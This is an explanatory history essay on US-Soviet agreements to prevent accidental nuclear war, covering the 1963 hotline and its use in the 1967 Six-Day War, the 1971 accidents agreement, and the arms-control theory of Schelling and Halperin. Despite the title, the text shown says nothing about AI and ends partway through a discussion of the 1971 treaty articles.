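# Cold War agreements to prevent accidental war during the arms race, and what they suggest for AI

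## Accidental war and the arms race before 1963

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements to reduce the risk of nuclear war starting by accident or misunderstanding. In 1963 they set up a hotline, a direct and permanently staffed communications link for emergencies. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once of nuclear accidents, in 1972 they adopted rules of conduct for warships and military aircraft near each other, and in 1987 they agreed to open two linked offices that would exchange notifications around the clock. None of these four agreements removed or capped any weapons, and over the same years the two countries added thousands of warheads to their arsenals.

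Such cooperation may show that rivals who can agree about one shared danger can go on to agree about others, or these rivals may have agreed only because the agreements did not restrict their competition. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) asks whether the way the superpowers avoided nuclear war holds lessons for the United States and China as new technologies change military competition. He finds the ideas behind that history less sound than their reputation suggests.

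### Kinds of war and kinds of gain

A deliberate war is one that a government decides to fight. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the Americans stationed there, but it resulted from a political decision that had developed over months. The United States had demanded that Japan give up its conquests in Southeast Asia and its holdings in China, and according to Gavin, all sides understood that these demands made war very likely.

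An accidental war is one that no government chose, set off by a technical fault, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. No nuclear war has started this way, so the examples are hypothetical. In a Moscow radio talk in November 1958, the speaker asked listeners to consider American bombers flying toward the Soviet border with hydrogen bombs aboard, and what might happen if one airman acted irresponsibly or the equipment failed. The speaker added that an atomic bomb had already fallen from an American aircraft onto American soil. American monitors transcribed the talk along with TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958).

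An inadvertent war results from deliberate moves that neither side meant to lead to war, usually because one side misreads the other. The standard example is July 1914. Gavin reports that most historians now see that war as the outcome of a deliberate political process. They reject the view, common in the 1950s, that the European powers mobilized for fear of being caught unready, that each mobilization provoked the next, and that the result was a world war nobody wanted. Gavin also calls the historical evidence for accidental and inadvertent war thin in general, which is a fair reason not to treat such wars as typical. But the armies of 1914 moved by rail over days and weeks, so they are a poor guide, in either direction, to weapons that arrive within the hour. Gavin himself grants that the strategists' worry was understandable.

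People at the time often didn't separate these categories. A panel under the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in May 1961 that it had mostly treated surprise attack, accidental war and war by miscalculation as one problem. But they need different remedies. A lock on a warhead can stop an unauthorized launch, but it won't prevent one side from misreading the other's mobilization. A rule that keeps warships apart helps with misreading but not with a faulty radar.

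In an arms race, rivals compete to build more or better weapons, each responding to the other. It can be hard to show that they are responding to each other. Gavin cites a history of the Soviet-American competition, based on documents that are still classified, which largely ruled out racing as the explanation for what each side built and deployed. An arms race also doesn't have to end in war. Britain and France competed intensely at sea in the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other.

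A state can judge an agreement by its absolute gains, meaning what it gets, or by its relative gains, meaning how much more or less it gets than its rival. Suppose a treaty makes war less likely and also lets one side photograph the other's missile bases. Both sides gain in absolute terms, but the side taking the photographs gains more. Scholars later argued at length about how much governments care which side gains more.

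The 1963, 1971, 1972 and 1987 agreements are all confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as notifications or rules of conduct, that make intentions clearer without limiting weapons. Emma Ashford, in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021), traces such measures to the 1960s, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. She thinks they achieve a good deal, but argues that they do not transform relations between states and cannot stop a state determined to overturn the existing order.

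### Warning time and forces on alert

For most of the 1950s the most important weapon was the bomber, which needed hours to reach the other country and could turn back on the way. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a digest of documents from 1958 to 1960, describes American procedures, first called "Fail Safe" and then "Positive Control", under which bombers would take off quickly on warning and return if the alarm proved false. An intercontinental missile covers the same distance in about thirty minutes and cannot be recalled. The Gaither Panel, which advised President Eisenhower in November 1957, expected that within twelve to twenty years each side would be able to annihilate the other. It wanted urgent study of the danger that one side would then misjudge whether an attack was under way.

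Speed was dangerous when combined with an advantage to striking first. The side that did so might destroy much of the other's force on the ground and so suffer less in return. Suppose a country loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if peace holds. When an alarm sounds, striking means a certain loss of 60, while waiting means an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real. If that probability is above 60 percent, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls Schelling's phrase for this, "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

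The sum also suggests two remedies that could work. The first is for both sides to put their missiles in submarines or hardened silos. Striking first then saves little, the 60 rises toward 100, and a government can wait until it is nearly certain. Schelling had such weapons in mind when he asked, in his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". The second remedy is to leave the weapons as they are and improve the government's estimate of whether the alarm is real. A message from the other capital can do that if the government receiving it believes it. Schelling also insisted in the article that accidents do not cause wars, since somebody still has to decide to fight, and that the cure therefore includes constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents.

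People disagreed about how close the danger was. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper that strongly influenced Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter called the nuclear balance precarious and thought deterrence would keep working only with sustained effort. Others thought a few weapons certain to survive an attack would deter anyone. If so, a government had much less reason to launch its weapons at the first alarm.

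### The Geneva conference of 1958

The first East-West conference on surprise attack opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 and failed without settling an agenda. Five delegations came from NATO (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy) and five from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance (the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania). Moscow called it useless to discuss surprise attack without steps toward disarmament, in a note transmitted by TASS. Its chief delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, asked for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closing of bases on foreign territory and cuts in conventional forces. William Foster, who led the American delegation, kept to the technical side of the problem and would speak only of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, not of "preventing" it.

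Moscow made a concrete offer of control posts at railway junctions, large ports and important highways, and aerial photography within 800 kilometers of the line between the two alliances in Europe. A second zone would cover part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Photographing the whole of either country would wait until the final stage of disarmament. Foster thought the inspection measures for the European zone were obviously inadequate, and two American generals who heard his report suspected that the Soviets stressed ground forces to keep inspectors away from missiles.

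The conference adjourned on 18 December without a date for resuming. According to The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958), Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack".

That was propaganda, but it pointed to a real difficulty. Early in 1959, Foster told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Soviet secrecy was a valuable military asset and not just a neurosis, because a missile base that the enemy cannot find is as safe as one built to withstand attack. His remarks appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* and members of an advisory panel. The Americans had secrets of their own to protect. George Kistiakowsky, a scientist who had attended the talks, admitted to Eisenhower that the delegation had presented papers in favor of inspection while he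 privately grew increasingly worried about it. Inspectors would learn in detail how the United States deployed and protected its striking forces. If the system then failed to give warning, the result would be "great net advantage to the Soviets", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Kistiakowsky also saw no way to monitor missile-carrying submarines.

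This worry, voiced in secret with no public to impress, is about relative gains. It is also about an absolute loss, because exposed forces are easier to destroy whatever the other side reveals in exchange. Kistiakowsky and Foster both came home thinking that inspection should go together with limits on weapons. This moved them some way toward the linkage the Soviet delegation had demanded, though on a far smaller scale. Before the conference, James Killian had warned in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that the talks could not stay technical for long.

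Eisenhower acknowledged the difficulties and asked what the alternative was. The conference did not explore one answer, which was to ask much less of each side. For example, a government can tell the other side about an accident without opening its bases to inspectors.

### Schelling and Halperin's argument

Schelling later said the Geneva conference had helped form his thinking. He set out his own views in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in a journal as Schelling (2005)), and then in a book with Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The book grew out of a summer study at Harvard and MIT and reached members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

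Their premise was that the nature of the weapons themselves did much to determine how likely war was. The two countries were to some extent "trapped by our military technology". Both could lose, so a Soviet gain was not always an American loss, and the two therefore had common interests even while they prepared to fight each other. Both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage, and both wanted to avoid being drawn into war by a false alarm, a loss of control or a third country.

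None of this required trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might get in the way, because it would obscure the common interest. He pointed out that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while hating each other. Disarmament wasn't required either. If the aim was to make war less likely, two enemies might sensibly agree on fewer weapons, more weapons, different weapons, or arrangements that left existing weapons in place. An abstract from the same period, *The Future of Arms Control*, says, more cautiously, that it is not clear that the level of armament necessarily falls.

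Even hardened cold warriors could see some subjects on which the superpowers might negotiate. According to Jervis, what was new was that Schelling and Halperin found a common interest in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They argued that good arms control and good military policy need not be at odds, which took some courage while memories of McCarthyism were still fresh.

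This argument helps explain the puzzle of 1963 to 1987. If arms control means managing the danger of weapons that both sides intend to keep, a government can set up a hotline and expand its arsenal under the same policy. Schelling also noticed that the unspoken understandings already in place in 1960 were mostly about what the two sides did with their weapons, rather than which weapons they had. For instance, patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. But he thought a single narrow measure may favor one side so plainly that the other refuses it, whereas in a large package the terms that favor one side tend to offset those that favor the other. By this reasoning, both sides are most likely to accept a narrow agreement when it gives neither much advantage.

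Schelling and Halperin's case has gaps. Jervis observes that they showed one way war could come but never compared it with the others. If the main danger is an aggressive state that doubts its opponent's will to fight, reassuring that state may be the wrong policy, and making its forces safer may be worse. Schelling's own advice points to a further problem. In July 1961, a few months after the book appeared, Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling proposed that, if the Berlin crisis led to nuclear use, the United States should choose its strikes for the risk they conveyed to Moscow rather than the targets they destroyed. Gavin rightly finds this proposal at odds with the book's argument. A government that uses the fear of uncontrolled war as a bargaining tool wants to avoid the war but keep some of the fear, so its interest in safety measures is real but limited.

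### The four agreements in outline

The terms of each agreement show which danger it addressed. *Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the American view that the hotline should serve military crises moving too fast for normal consultation. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline, which FAS also reprints, made each government responsible for the link on its own territory. The narrative accompanying the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists malfunction, human failure, misinterpreted incidents and unauthorized action, and so covers both accidental and inadvertent war. For the 1972 and 1987 agreements, the table follows the summaries in Saradzhyan's *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (2020).

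| Agreement | Danger addressed | What each side had to do | What it left unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 20 June 1963 | A crisis moving faster than ordinary diplomacy | Keep its end of the link working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government | All weapons; the decision whether to use the link |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | Accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon; misreading of an unexplained event | Maintain the safeguards it considered necessary; notify the other at once of accidents or unidentified objects on warning systems that raised a risk of nuclear war; announce planned missile launches beyond its territory toward the other | Numbers, types and readiness of weapons; the choice of safeguards |
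| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | Collisions and threatening maneuvers between ships and aircraft | Keep out of the other's formations; hold surveillance ships at a safe distance; refrain from simulated attacks; signal its maneuvers | The size of fleets, where they sailed, and surveillance itself |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers agreement, 15 September 1987 | Misunderstanding of missile launches and other military activity | Open a center in its capital and exchange notifications over a dedicated link | All weapons; the handling of crises, which stayed with the hotline and diplomats |

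## The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow

In 1958, the year of the failed Geneva conference, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials that the two leaders have a direct link. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that Gorkin raised the idea with both Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960 and found them interested. It also says that Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not do so. A presidential task force also recommended a link that year. According to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, neither the military nor the State Department approved, which seems inconsistent with Rusk's advice.

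By the summer of 1962, both governments had included better communication between heads of government in their draft treaties on general disarmament. But the Soviet Union would not agree to this measure apart from the rest of its disarmament program, as FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains. The two sides were far apart on disarmament, so although both wanted a link, they could not have one until they agreed on the rest.

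### Slow messages in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through their embassies. Gateway to Russia's *How did the Washington-Moscow hotline come about?* reports that a message sent through official channels took six to 13 hours to transmit and decipher. At that rate, a question and its answer took 12 to 26 hours.

Forces on alert can do a great deal in that time. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes how Kennedy and his advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev near the height of the crisis and had to guess what Moscow intended. Miller grants that ambiguity sometimes helps to end a crisis by letting a leader back down without admitting it. But both governments came away from October 1962 alarmed by how badly they had communicated.

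The hotline later cut the delay to minutes. The State Department's published notes give sending and receiving times for fourteen hotline messages of June 1967. Twelve arrived within eight minutes, and the slowest took 27. Translation added a little more time. On the evening of 6 June, for example, Moscow began sending at 6:07 Washington time, the American terminal had the text at 6:10, and President Johnson had a rough spoken translation at 6:15.

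### The agreement and the equipment

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, on war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The paper thus covered both accidental and inadvertent war. It warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". The Americans also said governments could adopt its measures one at a time. This removed the obstacle of the previous summer, and on 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the proposed link. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and it took effect that day.

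When the hotline agreement was announced, Kennedy (1963, *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "other more encompassing measures will follow".

The hotline used teletype machines, which print typed text at the far end of a line. It was never a telephone, although the first proposals had been for one. Officials feared that leaders speaking directly would answer in haste, lose their tempers or phrase things badly, and that interpreters would make mistakes. Typed messages gave both leaders time to think. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. IEEE-USA InSight notes that its first leg used TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable. A radio circuit served as a backup.

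Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Each government therefore controlled its own wording but needed teleprinters that could print the other's alphabet. Under the annex to the memorandum, reprinted by FAS, each gave the other four sets of teleprinters free of charge, with a year's spare parts.

Encryption was a harder problem, because neither side would show the other its secret ciphers. The two governments settled on one-time tape, a method that is no less secure when others know how it works. A teleprinter represents each character as five signals, written here as ones and zeros. The sending machine compares each signal with the next one on a tape of random signals, and transmits 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the character is 10110 and the tape reads 01100, the machine sends 11010. The receiving machine, which has a copy of the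 tape, compares 11010 with 01100 and recovers 10110. If the tape is truly random and the operators never use it twice, an eavesdropper without a copy learns only the length of the message, because any text of that length could equally have produced the same transmission.

Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy in its capital. The encryption machines came from STK, a Norwegian firm. A 1976 photograph on Crypto Museum's website shows them in the Pentagon's terminal room, next to American teletypes and East German machines with Cyrillic keys. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW that both governments also liked teletype because nobody could tap it. Strictly speaking, people could tap the cable, but the encryption made this useless.

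### Satellites in 1971 and facsimile in 1984

The cable crossed several countries, and a cut anywhere would have left only the radio. The SALT delegations therefore set up a working group on the link alongside the one on nuclear accidents, and the two governments signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971. The hotline agreement added two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya II. According to FAS's *Annex to the Agreement*, each country built a ground station on its own territory for the other's satellite circuit. Each also set up several terminals, with only one connected at a time, so that the loss of one building would not cut the link. Neither side paid the other for the circuits. They came into service in January 1978, more than six years after the signing. The radio circuit then closed, and the cable stayed as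 a backup.

Even the improved link was much better suited to preventing a nuclear war than to ending one, because it might not have survived the war. Schelling had argued that fast communication could help enemies keep a war limited, and above all stop one that neither had wanted. But Miller quotes a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar judgment in 1991.

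President Reagan proposed the next upgrade in May 1983, after a study that Congress had ordered. Talks began in Moscow that August, and after three more rounds the two sides agreed on 17 July 1984 to add facsimile machines. These entered service in 1986 and let leaders send maps and charts as well as text. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984), the system kept the old encryption principle but used newer parts. A microprocessor combined the digital image with random data from a floppy disk. The Americans supplied the security devices, and the Soviet side paid for those it received. The negotiation was surprisingly ordinary, given how poor relations were at the time.

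### Test messages and the first crisis message

Accounts of the hotline's first use disagree, mostly because they count different kinds of traffic. On 30 August 1963 Washington sent "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which uses every letter and numeral on the keyboard. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sunset over the city. An AFP report says the operators kept testing the line every hour, and it describes Kennedy's assassination that November as the "first hotline alert". The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a personal website, mentions only annual New Year's greetings before June 1967.

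The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies the hotline's first substantive message as the one Washington received from Premier Alexei Kosygin at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. JTA's press account *Readers Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968) dated the first use "in anger" to 6 June and counted five uses in the war. The declassified documents show twenty messages. According to Simon and Simon, nineteen passed between Johnson and Kosygin, and the other repeated a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

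### The Six-Day War

Neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. On 12 May the Soviet leadership passed Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then expelled United Nations forces from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, which Israel regarded as an act of war. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters through their embassies on 27 and 28 May, but Kosygin did not answer Johnson's appeal for parallel action.

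Kosygin's first hotline message asked Johnson to use American influence on Israel to stop the fighting. Johnson's answer left Washington an hour later. It began "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said he had been startled and that the Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, told the story in 1968, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The mistake did no harm, but it shows how easily people can misread each other even over a link built to prevent misunderstandings.

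Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, prepared Kosygin's opening message before the 1967 war and used it to gain time for its Arab allies. Their evidence is circumstantial. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only Egypt and Israel, although Syria and Jordan were also fighting by then, and Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment beforehand. They admit that Moscow may simply not have known how the battle was going.

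Cairo had alleged that American carrier aircraft were attacking Egypt, and crowds were attacking American missions in Arab countries. On 6 June, in a *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson denied the charge and pointed out that "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet navy did know, because its ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June. Moscow asked those ships whether American planes had taken part, they reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a story that Moscow had already dropped.

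The same message caused confusion about the cease-fire. Johnson urged Kosygin to support a resolution that combined a cease-fire with withdrawal. Kosygin did not reply for more than eight hours, and in that time the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a cease-fire alone. Thompson believed Kosygin would have preferred to get out of that resolution, and recalled that the Americans decided to take advantage of it. In Simon and Simon's account, Gromyko had authorized Fedorenko to accept a simple cease-fire if he could get nothing better. In both accounts, the leaders could exchange messages in minutes, but Moscow's instructions to its diplomats in New York moved more slowly.

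The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet prepared to send armed aircraft toward the ship, and Soviet observers could easily have mistaken them for an American strike on Egypt. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed this on to President Nasser of Egypt. Walt Rostow, Johnson's adviser, said that preventing such misreadings was "one reason the link was created", and Thompson thought the message had made a big impression in Moscow.

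The timing supports them. An American official had telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the same news at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message. Yet according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline.

Johnson's message, though, left out part of the aircraft's mission and was already out of date. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a copy of the official documents, includes the fleet's orders. The commander had authorized the pilots to use force "including destruction" to protect the *Liberty*, and by 10:40 he had ordered all strikes recalled. Probably nobody meant to deceive, and the message was correct on the essential point that the planes posed no threat to Egypt.

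Two days later Kosygin used the link to make a threat. Israel was still advancing in Syria, the ally Moscow cared about most. At 8:48 a.m. on 10 June he wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, and that this "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Washington demand that Israel halt unconditionally, and said Moscow would warn Israel of "necessary actions", including military ones. He ended by asking for Johnson's views.

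Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". In *Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders reports that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, recalled people in the Situation Room speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. The advisers worried that a polite answer would look like retreat. Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:39, saying that Israel had promised to stop and that Washington had no means of reaching the Syrian government. He had also approved an order turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, but did not mention the fleet to Kosygin. Helms expected the Soviet submarines watching it to report the change of course at once.

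Johnson thus reassured Kosygin in writing and warned him with ships, relying for both on what Soviet forces could see for themselves. This was risky because a government can easily read the ships as the real message, though the Soviet government did not do so this time. Kosygin replied that Johnson's information about the cease-fire "is not borne out", and after two more messages from Johnson and one from Kosygin, the exchange ended at noon. By then the fighting was dying down.

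The hotline's contribution is uncertain. Miller notes that the crisis eased partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. But the exchanges did affect what American officials told Israel. That morning Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the Israeli ambassador that the United States had passed Israel's assurance of a cease-fire to the Russians, and warned that American credibility with them would suffer if it proved false. The hotline gave Johnson's government a reason to hold Israel to its word, which may have mattered as much as anything Johnson wrote to Kosygin.

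### Later crises

After June 1967 the hotline carried no crisis messages for four years. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of use during the Cold War. Scholars have ready access only to the 1967 correspondence, so what follows relies largely on participants' accounts.

During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow. Its purpose, he recalled in his memoirs, was "to keep up the pressure". Both governments used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when the United States also put its nuclear forces on alert. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter sent what he described as the toughest message of his presidency. In two of these three cases, Americans used the hotline deliberately to apply pressure, so the Soviet Union was not alone in doing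 so when Kosygin made his threat in 1967.

### What the hotline cost, and the objections to it

The link required almost no military sacrifice from either side. In 1958 George Kistiakowsky had feared that inspectors would learn how the United States protected its striking forces. The hotline revealed no bases, delayed no weapons and, because it used one-time tapes, gave away no ciphers. Each government paid for its own share. The United States did supply encryption machines and, in 1984, microprocessors and disk drives, for which the Soviet Union paid. If either country gained more than the other, the difference was too small to affect the balance of forces.

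The objections at home were political. In their 1964 platform, Republicans complained that Kennedy's administration had alienated allies by opening a hotline with an enemy before it had one with a friend. But France set up its own link with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, which weakens the complaint. A stronger version is that two leaders who exchange messages quickly can settle matters that concern their allies before the allies have had a chance to speak. On 10 June 1967, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours.

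Speed can also mean that a government decides before hearing from its own sources. That same day, a KGB officer was to have lunch with an American official and sound him out on how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. The lunch took place too late to matter. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide without knowing what the officer learned.

Miller's main objection is that leaders can use a hotline for any purpose, including making threats or, if they want a war, misleading the other side. This is true, but leaders can also threaten and lie through embassies, so the objection counts against the hotline only if people believe hotline messages more readily. The record of 1967 suggests that they did not. Thompson went back to the Russian original, Helms tried to find out independently what was happening in Syria, and Moscow questioned its own ships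 before it dropped the charge about the carriers. A hotline message was most useful when the other side could check it.

A leader may also decline to use the link, as both did in May 1967, or may leave a message unanswered for hours. The memorandum obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not oblige the leader to reply. According to an analysis quoted by Miller, hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want the crisis resolved. This is a stronger condition than Schelling set. Johnson's advisers had little trust in the Soviet leadership on 10 June and were moving a fleet while they wrote. But they assumed that Kosygin wanted to avoid a war with the United States, and that was enough to keep the exchange going.

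Miller concludes that the hotline is an insurance policy worth having. This is easy to accept because the hotline placed little burden on either government. The burden was small largely because the agreement left each government free to decide when to write, what to write and whether to answer, but that freedom also meant that neither could count on the other to use the link well.

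## The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 required the American and Soviet governments to tell each other at once if an accident with a nuclear weapon, or an unexplained object on a warning system, could lead to war. The memorandum that created the hotline had not required either leader to send a message. The two governments agreed to this while they were still far from agreeing on limits for the weapons themselves.

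### A by-product of the arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in 1969 and moved between Helsinki and Vienna. According to the State Department, delegates talking outside the main sessions found early on that both sides were worried about accidental war. The delegations therefore set up a working group, in addition to the one on the hotline, to settle what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident.

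The minutes of a White House meeting on 8 December 1970, *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), suggest why such subjects moved faster than the rest. Henry Kissinger chaired the meeting, and most of the hour was spent on weapons. The Soviet delegation wanted SALT to take account of American aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union. Kissinger's colleagues couldn't agree on what to call these aircraft or which ones to count. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, thought that only about 100 of the several hundred that could carry nuclear weapons might be reserved for that purpose. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that the others could switch to nuclear weapons in about an hour. He also feared that any concession would start an argument with Moscow every time a carrier entered the Mediterranean. Kissinger observed that the administration was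 building one kind of missile defense system, justifying a second to Congress and negotiating with the Soviets about a third.

When the panel turned to the hotline, it agreed within a few minutes to suggest that American and Soviet experts study improvements together. Kissinger said that "at least one thing" would then come out of the Helsinki talks.

To limit a weapon, governments must define it, count it, check the count, and judge whether the totals are fair. A limit also affects allies who rely on the weapon. The accident measures avoided these difficulties. Neither side had to reveal how many missiles it had or where it kept them, and a government that broke the agreement by hiding an accident would gain no warheads. Each side therefore had little reason to fear that the other would gain more from the agreement, a concern that had troubled George Kistiakowsky after the Geneva conference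 of 1958.

Even so, either side could have held back the accident measures in 1971 as a bargaining chip. Moscow had done something similar in 1962, when it refused to separate the hotline from its program for general disarmament. On 4 August 1971 President Nixon instead authorized his delegation to conclude the measures "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT", as the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) records. He wanted an executive agreement, which a president can make without a Senate vote, but he told officials to consult Congress and the allies before anyone signed.

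That September, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, sent Kissinger a draft communiqué showing that the talks on accidents and the hotline were well ahead of those on limiting arms. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, published in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Smith (1971) listed the accident and hotline agreements as complete, with a date for signing. On missile defenses he reported only "various areas of agreement", and on offensive weapons only that the delegations had considered the matter. The White House announced the two finished agreements on 24 September, and Secretary of State William Rogers and Gromyko signed them six days later.

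Smith's draft also predicted that the agreements would have "a positive influence" on the arms talks. The two governments signed the first limits on weapons on 26 May 1972, but this is weak evidence for his prediction because they were already moving toward arms limits before the accident agreement. On 20 May 1971, four months before signing it, they had announced that they would concentrate that year on limiting missile defenses.

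Some people at the time worried that side issues would instead delay the main talks. In late August, Kissinger (1971) complained in *Cable to Gerard Smith from Henry A. Kissinger* of the round's "leisurely pace" and of "too many byways". If the accident talks were one of the byways, they did not delay the main talks for long. Barnaby (1972), in *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, a paper for a conference in Geneva, called the 1972 accords the first substantive ones from 127 sessions, which implies that the accident agreement was less substantive.

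### Keeping China out of the text

The accident agreement was easy to separate from the question of weapons, but politics was harder to keep out. In July 1970 the Soviet delegation proposed that the two countries act jointly against any third country that launched a "provocative attack", meaning one designed to draw them into war with each other. The obvious candidate was China, which had nuclear weapons and had fought Soviet troops on their common border the year before. The United States rejected the proposal completely.

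Two smaller Soviet suggestions would also have brought in third countries. One was a clause allowing other states to join. In April 1971 the Americans told the Soviet delegates not to propose it formally, and the Soviets did not raise it again. The other was to apply the general duty to avoid misunderstandings to "all other situations involving nuclear weapons". The Americans thought this wording implied that the two powers would report to each other on other countries' nuclear activities. The final text covers only "unexplained nuclear incidents". An announced Chinese nuclear test, for instance, would have fallen under the Soviet wording but not under the American one.

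These details come from *Talking Points* (1971), notes for Kissinger to use in briefing a Chinese intermediary on 16 August. Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing the month before, and Nixon was planning to go there too. According to the notes, Washington did not want to appear to be making "joint moves with respect to others". The notes also repeat an offer to sign the same type of agreement with China.

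A measure that restricts no weapons can thus still worry a third country, which may see the measure as the start of a partnership against it. The Americans dealt with this by narrowing the text and telling Beijing its contents before making them public. They wanted to reassure China because they were courting it as a counterweight to Moscow.

### What the articles require

The agreement has nine short articles, and the first six contain its substance.

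Article 1 requires each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Under Article 3, each side must report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications, but only if war could result.

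Article 4 is the only one that deals with routine events. It requires each party to give advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will leave that party's territory in the direction of the other. This left out many tests, because the Soviet Union could fire long-range missiles from Central Asia to the Kamchatka peninsula without crossing its own borders. The article also sets no minimum warning period and does not specify what a notice must contain.

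Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted by the other, and each may offer or ask for information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the two sides choose any channel for other messages. The remaining articles provide for consultations, unlimited duration and entry into force on signature.

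Suppose that in the late 1970s a fault launches a single armed missile from a Soviet silo toward North America. The safeguards that the Soviet Union thought sufficient under Article 1 have failed. Article 2 now obliges Moscow to tell Washington immediately and to destroy the missile if it can. If the missile has no mechanism for destroying it in flight, Moscow can only warn Washington.

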